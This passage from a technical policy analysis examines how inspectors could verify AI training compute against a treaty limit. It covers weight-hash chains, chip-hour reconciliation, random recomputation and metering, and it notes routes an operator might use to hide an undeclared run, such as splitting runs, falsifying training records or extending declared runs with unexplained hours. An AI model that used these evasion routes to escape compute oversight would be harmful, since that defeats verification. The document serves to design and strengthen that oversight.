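For every job, the list should give the type of work, the chips, the start and end times, and the model before and after. Large developers probably have most of this information already. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), they probably track compute meticulously to manage costs, and the main difficulty is sorting it by use. Some governments also collect related reports. In China, operators report their computing capacity every quarter, inspectors visit at least a tenth of machine rooms at random, and provincial authorities inspect electricity and traffic meters (*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable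 Compute*, 2026). But these reports cover how much capacity exists, not which jobs used it.

The inspector needs a separate record to check the chip-hours against. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the accelerator-hours they billed. A company that lends chips to its own researchers may not bill them, so the nearest equivalent to a bill is the log of the controller that moves chips between serving and training.

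To link the jobs, the operator gives the inspector a hash of the weights at the start and end of each one. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. If Tuesday's job starts from the hash on which Monday's job ended, it continued Monday's run. The inspector can then add up the compute along the chain:

total compute of a model = compute of its latest job + total compute of the model that job started from

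The operator has to prove that a job with no predecessor started from scratch. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed. The inspector can run the same program and compare the result. Without such a rule, an operator could report one long run as many short ones. Fine-tuning can't start from random weights, so its records have to trace back to a model whose compute the inspector already knows.

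Small jobs need records too. Shavit points out that without the record of a run, an inspector can't tell whether a set of weights came from a large run or a small one. This could mean keeping a lot of records, since half of ByteDance's training jobs finished within about 13 minutes.

### A month in which the hours don't add up

Suppose the 50,000-chip example site is allowed to train, with a limit of 10^24 FLOP per run. The controller's log shows that 20,000 chips were released from serving for nine useful hours on each of 30 nights. The operator's job list covers only part of that time.

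| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Lent by serving | 5,400,000 |
| Nine training runs of 400,000 each | 3,600,000 |
| Batch inference | 900,000 |
| Work lost to evictions and restarts | 200,000 |
| Not accounted for | 700,000 |

At 40 percent of peak speed, a chip performs 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so each declared training run used 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is within the limit. If the hashes showed that one of the nine runs had continued another, the two together would total 1.15 × 10^24 FLOP and exceed the limit.

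The missing 700,000 chip-hours are enough for another 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose the operator explains half of them, saying that serving used 200,000 when it took chips back early on several busy nights, and that chips were idle for another 150,000 while waiting for jobs.

The inspector can check the busy nights against traffic records. 200,000 chip-hours would produce about 1.3 trillion tokens at the speed of DeepSeek's serving nodes. If traffic on those nights was higher than usual by roughly that many tokens, the explanation is plausible. A smaller increase wouldn't disprove it, because chips running small batches can stay busy while producing few tokens.

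The idle time is harder to check with the site meter. If those chips had been training, they would have used an extra 83 megawatt-hours, less than 1 percent of the site's energy during the lent hours. Meters on individual servers would easily show the difference, because an idle H100 with a program loaded draws about a fifth as much power as one in training. Baker and colleagues suggest counting chip-hours with electricity meters on the power units that supply the servers.

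If both explanations hold, 350,000 chip-hours remain unexplained, or 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP. A separate run of that size would be within the limit, though undeclared. But if the operator used those hours to extend one of the nine declared runs, that run would total 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP. The inspector therefore has to check the declared runs for unreported training as well as look for a tenth run.

An unexplained remainder isn't proof of a violation. Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for clarification, then, if necessary, investigating particular jobs or staff. After that, the inspector could ask for more intrusive checks or, in an extreme case, a temporary shutdown of the chips.

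The example also takes the operator's chip-hours at face value. If the inspector has verified only the number of operations in each run, they have to convert it:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation)

To be safe, the inspector has to assume a high utilisation. If they assume 50 percent and the nine runs achieved only 40, the runs account for only 2.88 million chip-hours. An honest operator would then appear to have 720,000 chip-hours unaccounted for, slightly more than the gap in the example. Baker and colleagues propose using the best utilisation achievable in practice and helping operators reach it.

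Small gaps in the accounts also add up over time. The site has 438 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs 0.16 percent of them, a run of 10^25 needs 1.6 percent, and a run of 10^26 needs 16 percent. If the accounts explained 95 percent of the year's chip-hours, the remaining 5 percent would be too little for an undeclared run of 10^26 at this speed but enough for three of 10^25.

### Recomputing random samples

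The accounts could balance and still be false, so the inspector has to check that the declared training took place. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying scientists' training runs, divides a run into segments of a fixed number of steps. For each segment, the scientist saves the starting checkpoint, the list of data used and the final weights. After each pass through the data, the scientist publishes a single hash covering all the segments. A random draw selects the segments to check only after the hash is published. The verifier restores the starting checkpoint of each selected segment, repeats the steps, and measures how far the new weights are from the recorded ones, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment.

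The comparison has to allow some error because, as Shavit notes, hardware noise makes even two honest repetitions diverge. *OVIG* (2026) uses a similar procedure for customers who pay someone else to train a model. The provider receives payment only if every sampled segment falls within a measured error limit.

The inspector doesn't need to recompute much, because the formula for sampling chips also works for training records. If 300 checks find no false records, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that at most 1 percent of the records are false, however large the fleet, according to Cankaya's calculation in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

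At the example site, an operator who invented training records to cover a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would have to falsify about 19 percent of the month's training. Fourteen checks would have a 95 percent chance of exposing the false records. If each declared run used 4,000 chips for 100 hours and each check repeated a six-minute segment, the checks would take 5,600 chip-hours, or 0.16 percent of the declared training. A cluster of 200 similar chips could finish them in 28 hours if it ran the model as efficiently.

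Random checks are much worse at finding a false link between two jobs, because the false link affects only one transition among thousands of segments. Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as looking for abrupt jumps in the size of the weight changes.

Off-peak training also complicates the recomputation. Cankaya's method for reproducing a calculation exactly requires a record of the hardware, the software versions, the batch size and how the operator divided the model among the chips. If the operator borrows a different number of chips for a run each night, some of these details may change too.

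Reinforcement learning is even harder to audit. Shavit suggests that operators commit to their training data before a run starts, which would make false records harder to construct. But in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its data during the run, and Shavit sees no obvious way to extend the idea to it. This is a serious gap at a site that backfills, because rollouts are among the jobs best suited to borrowed chips.

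Checkpoints also need a lot of storage, since one checkpoint of a large model can take terabytes. The nine runs in the example would produce 9,000 checkpoints. With the procedure in *SciCheck*, the operator keeps only the segments selected in each draw and deletes the rest. Cankaya would keep the evidence longer so that inspectors can examine it again with better software. A nightly draw would save most of the storage but leave inspectors little evidence to re-examine.

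Even a complete set of records might not be conclusive. According to Shavit, the existing tests rely on rules of thumb, and researchers have constructed false training records that passed the original test.

### What the main proposals need

Shavit's scheme ties the records to the chips by requiring each stored weight snapshot to match a point in a declared run. Spreading an undeclared run over more nights barely lowers the chance of detection. The scheme needs secure logging, full training records, and a "trusted cluster" where the inspector can recompute segments of training without taking the operator's data away. Shavit expects the running costs to grow in proportion to the operator's compute, and thinks a 1 percent overhead would be much easier to accept than 20 percent.

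Compute accounting, as Baker and colleagues describe it, uses sensors outside the chips and compares the total with the declared work. They propose three ways to do this:

- **Count chip-hours and assume efficient work.** This needs a good estimate of achievable utilisation, which ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent across different kinds of work.
- **Estimate the number of operations from power.** The inspector also limits how many operations a chip may perform for each one the model needs. Training often repeats calculations to save memory, so a strict limit would make it less efficient.
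- **Match the physical signals to the declared work.** Only chip-hours with the expected pattern count as explained. Sensors like the one Kimpson tested could supply the pattern, given reliable reference recordings.

All three also need tamper-resistant sensors and a way to verify the declared work, such as recomputation. Baker and colleagues consider sensors outside the chip most suitable where a small undeclared share of compute isn't a major concern. At the example site, such sensors would suit a limit of 10^26 FLOP much better than one of 10^24. A processor attached to each chip could count operations more directly, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of such on-chip mechanisms.

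Cankaya's system starts with devices called taps, which copy the network traffic entering and leaving a group of servers and compute hashes of it. The inspector receives only the hashes. The operator keeps the data and a manifest that describes which job each part belongs to.

Later, the inspector picks hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the facility. Each side has its own computers there, so neither has to trust the other's. Both sides' computers check the data against the hashes and the manifest and repeat the calculation, and the system releases a result only if they agree. If the operator can't supply data that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, the inspector has to investigate, because the cause could be a technical fault.

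Cankaya argues that totals, such as the compute used to train a model, aren't enough to detect covert development or to enforce rules about which models may run and for what purpose. An inspector enforcing a limit on training compute does need the total for each model, but evidence about individual jobs makes that total harder to falsify.

The taps are harder to install at a site that backfills, because the same chips serve by day and train by night. Each monitored group can be as small as a few hundred accelerators when chips only serve, but for training it may have to include every chip in the run, or the inspector has to tap the much faster links between the chips.

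In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) place the taps only where traffic enters and leaves the data centre. They note that this prevents the covert removal of results but doesn't directly prevent hidden work. A run that stayed inside the data centre for 39 nights might therefore go unnoticed until the operator tried to use the model elsewhere.

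Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. It would use existing kinds of components, but engineers have yet to build and test the complete design.

### Doubts about whether the checks are ready

Clymer, in *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, asks whether governments could stop most training at short notice while still allowing inference. After about a week of research, Clymer concluded that the existing prototypes would probably be ineffective, mainly because so much of reinforcement learning is itself inference. To be confident of a substantial slowdown, Clymer wanted at least one of three measures:

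- proof that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the servers' computing or memory
- erasing the servers' memory every few minutes
- recomputation precise enough that less than 0.01 percent of the output could carry hidden data.

No known prototype met any of these thresholds. Current recomputation prototypes left about 1 percent of the output unverified, a hundred times the limit. Clymer estimated that any one of the measures would delay training for at least a year, unless AI greatly accelerated the search for new training methods.

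Clymer later added a note to the post that was more optimistic. After further discussion, Clymer thought that developers could build such measures at short notice, that proof of memory and recomputation were probably workable, and that prototypes of some of the measures would probably appear within months.

In the comments, one reader objected that recomputation would require operators to share their model weights with an adversary. Clymer agreed that this was a big downside but pointed to research on splitting a model into a small private part and a part that can be shared. Inspectors could then recompute only the private part, without learning what the whole model does. Another commenter suggested reading companies' internal documents, banning new releases, and checking that approved weights leave too little chip memory for training. Clymer accepted these as valid but had been looking for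 hardware-enforced measures that don't depend on trusting existing chips.

Clymer's thresholds are for stopping training on inference servers, so they don't apply directly to a site where some training is lawful. If 5 percent of the example site's chip-hours remained unexplained, those hours would be enough for 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP a month at ordinary training speed. That might be tolerable for an agreement meant to slow the largest projects, but it is more than twice the draft treaty's limit for a single run.

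### Simpler rules and their costs

A rule that restricts backfilling could reduce the amount of this accounting the inspector has to do. None of the proposals above includes an estimate of the losses from such rules, so the losses in the table are estimates for the example site, which lends 180,000 chip-hours a night, or 15 percent of its capacity.

| Rule | Operator's loss per night | Inspector's gain |
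|---|---|---|
| No training on serving chips | Up to 180,000 chip-hours (15% of the site) | Any training on these chips is a breach |
| Only batch inference at night | 90,000 (7.5%) if batch jobs fill half the lent time | Every night job uses a finished model and can be recomputed |
| Fixed lending hours | 40,000 (3.3%) if nine hours become seven | Known test hours and a ceiling on each night's training |
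| Training only on a separate metered feed | 45,000 (3.8%) if the feed supplies 15,000 chips instead of 20,000 | Much less serving load in the readings |

If the site banned training on serving chips, the operator would need 7,500 dedicated chips running around the clock to do the same training. Those chips would cost about $234 million at the H100 price in the draft treaty. The operator's real loss from the ban would be smaller if the serving chips did other work in their idle hours.

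The operator could also make the ban easier to enforce by limiting the network. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and only enough bandwidth out of it to carry text. Baker and colleagues add that if some chips can't practically be used for training, the inspector doesn't have to verify what else they did. But one group of 128 H100s could perform 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of peak, so the network limit is better suited to thresholds of 10^25 FLOP and above.

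A rule allowing only batch inference would be less of a burden for a company with plenty of it. Tencent's batch jobs occupied its serving GPUs for an additional 34.6 percent of the time. The rule would also exclude simulations and other work unrelated to AI, which Baker and colleagues say may need separate checks. To check compliance, the inspector could keep a list of approved models and recompute a sample of requests. Rollouts for a model still in training would fail this check because its changing weights wouldn't match the list. The operator would have to store the prompts, but Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would cost about 0.01 percent as much as processing them.

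Fixed lending hours are awkward for an operator whose demand varies. Runway uses five schedules a week, and a single window would have to suit the busiest nights. If that cut the useful hours from nine to seven, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 50 nights instead of 39. With fixed hours, the inspector could choose the hours for the rhythm test in advance and treat training at any other time as a breach, but would still need checkpoint chains to add up each model's compute.

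A separate feed has the same limitation. The chips on it could still serve users by day, but the operator could no longer lend whichever servers were free and would have to pay for the wiring. In return, a 1 percent meter error at idle would hide only about 140 training chips on that feed, compared with 600 on the whole site's supply. The other 35,000 chips could follow the stricter rules for a serving-only site.

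Whether to audit off-peak training or ban it depends largely on the compute limit. The example site would need 386 nights to reach 10^26 FLOP, so at that limit fairly rough accounts would be enough and a ban would waste a lot of capacity. The site can reach 10^24 FLOP in four nights, and ruling out such a run over a year would require accounts accurate to 0.16 percent. At that lower limit, allowing only batch inference at night is probably more practical, even though the operator loses more computing time.
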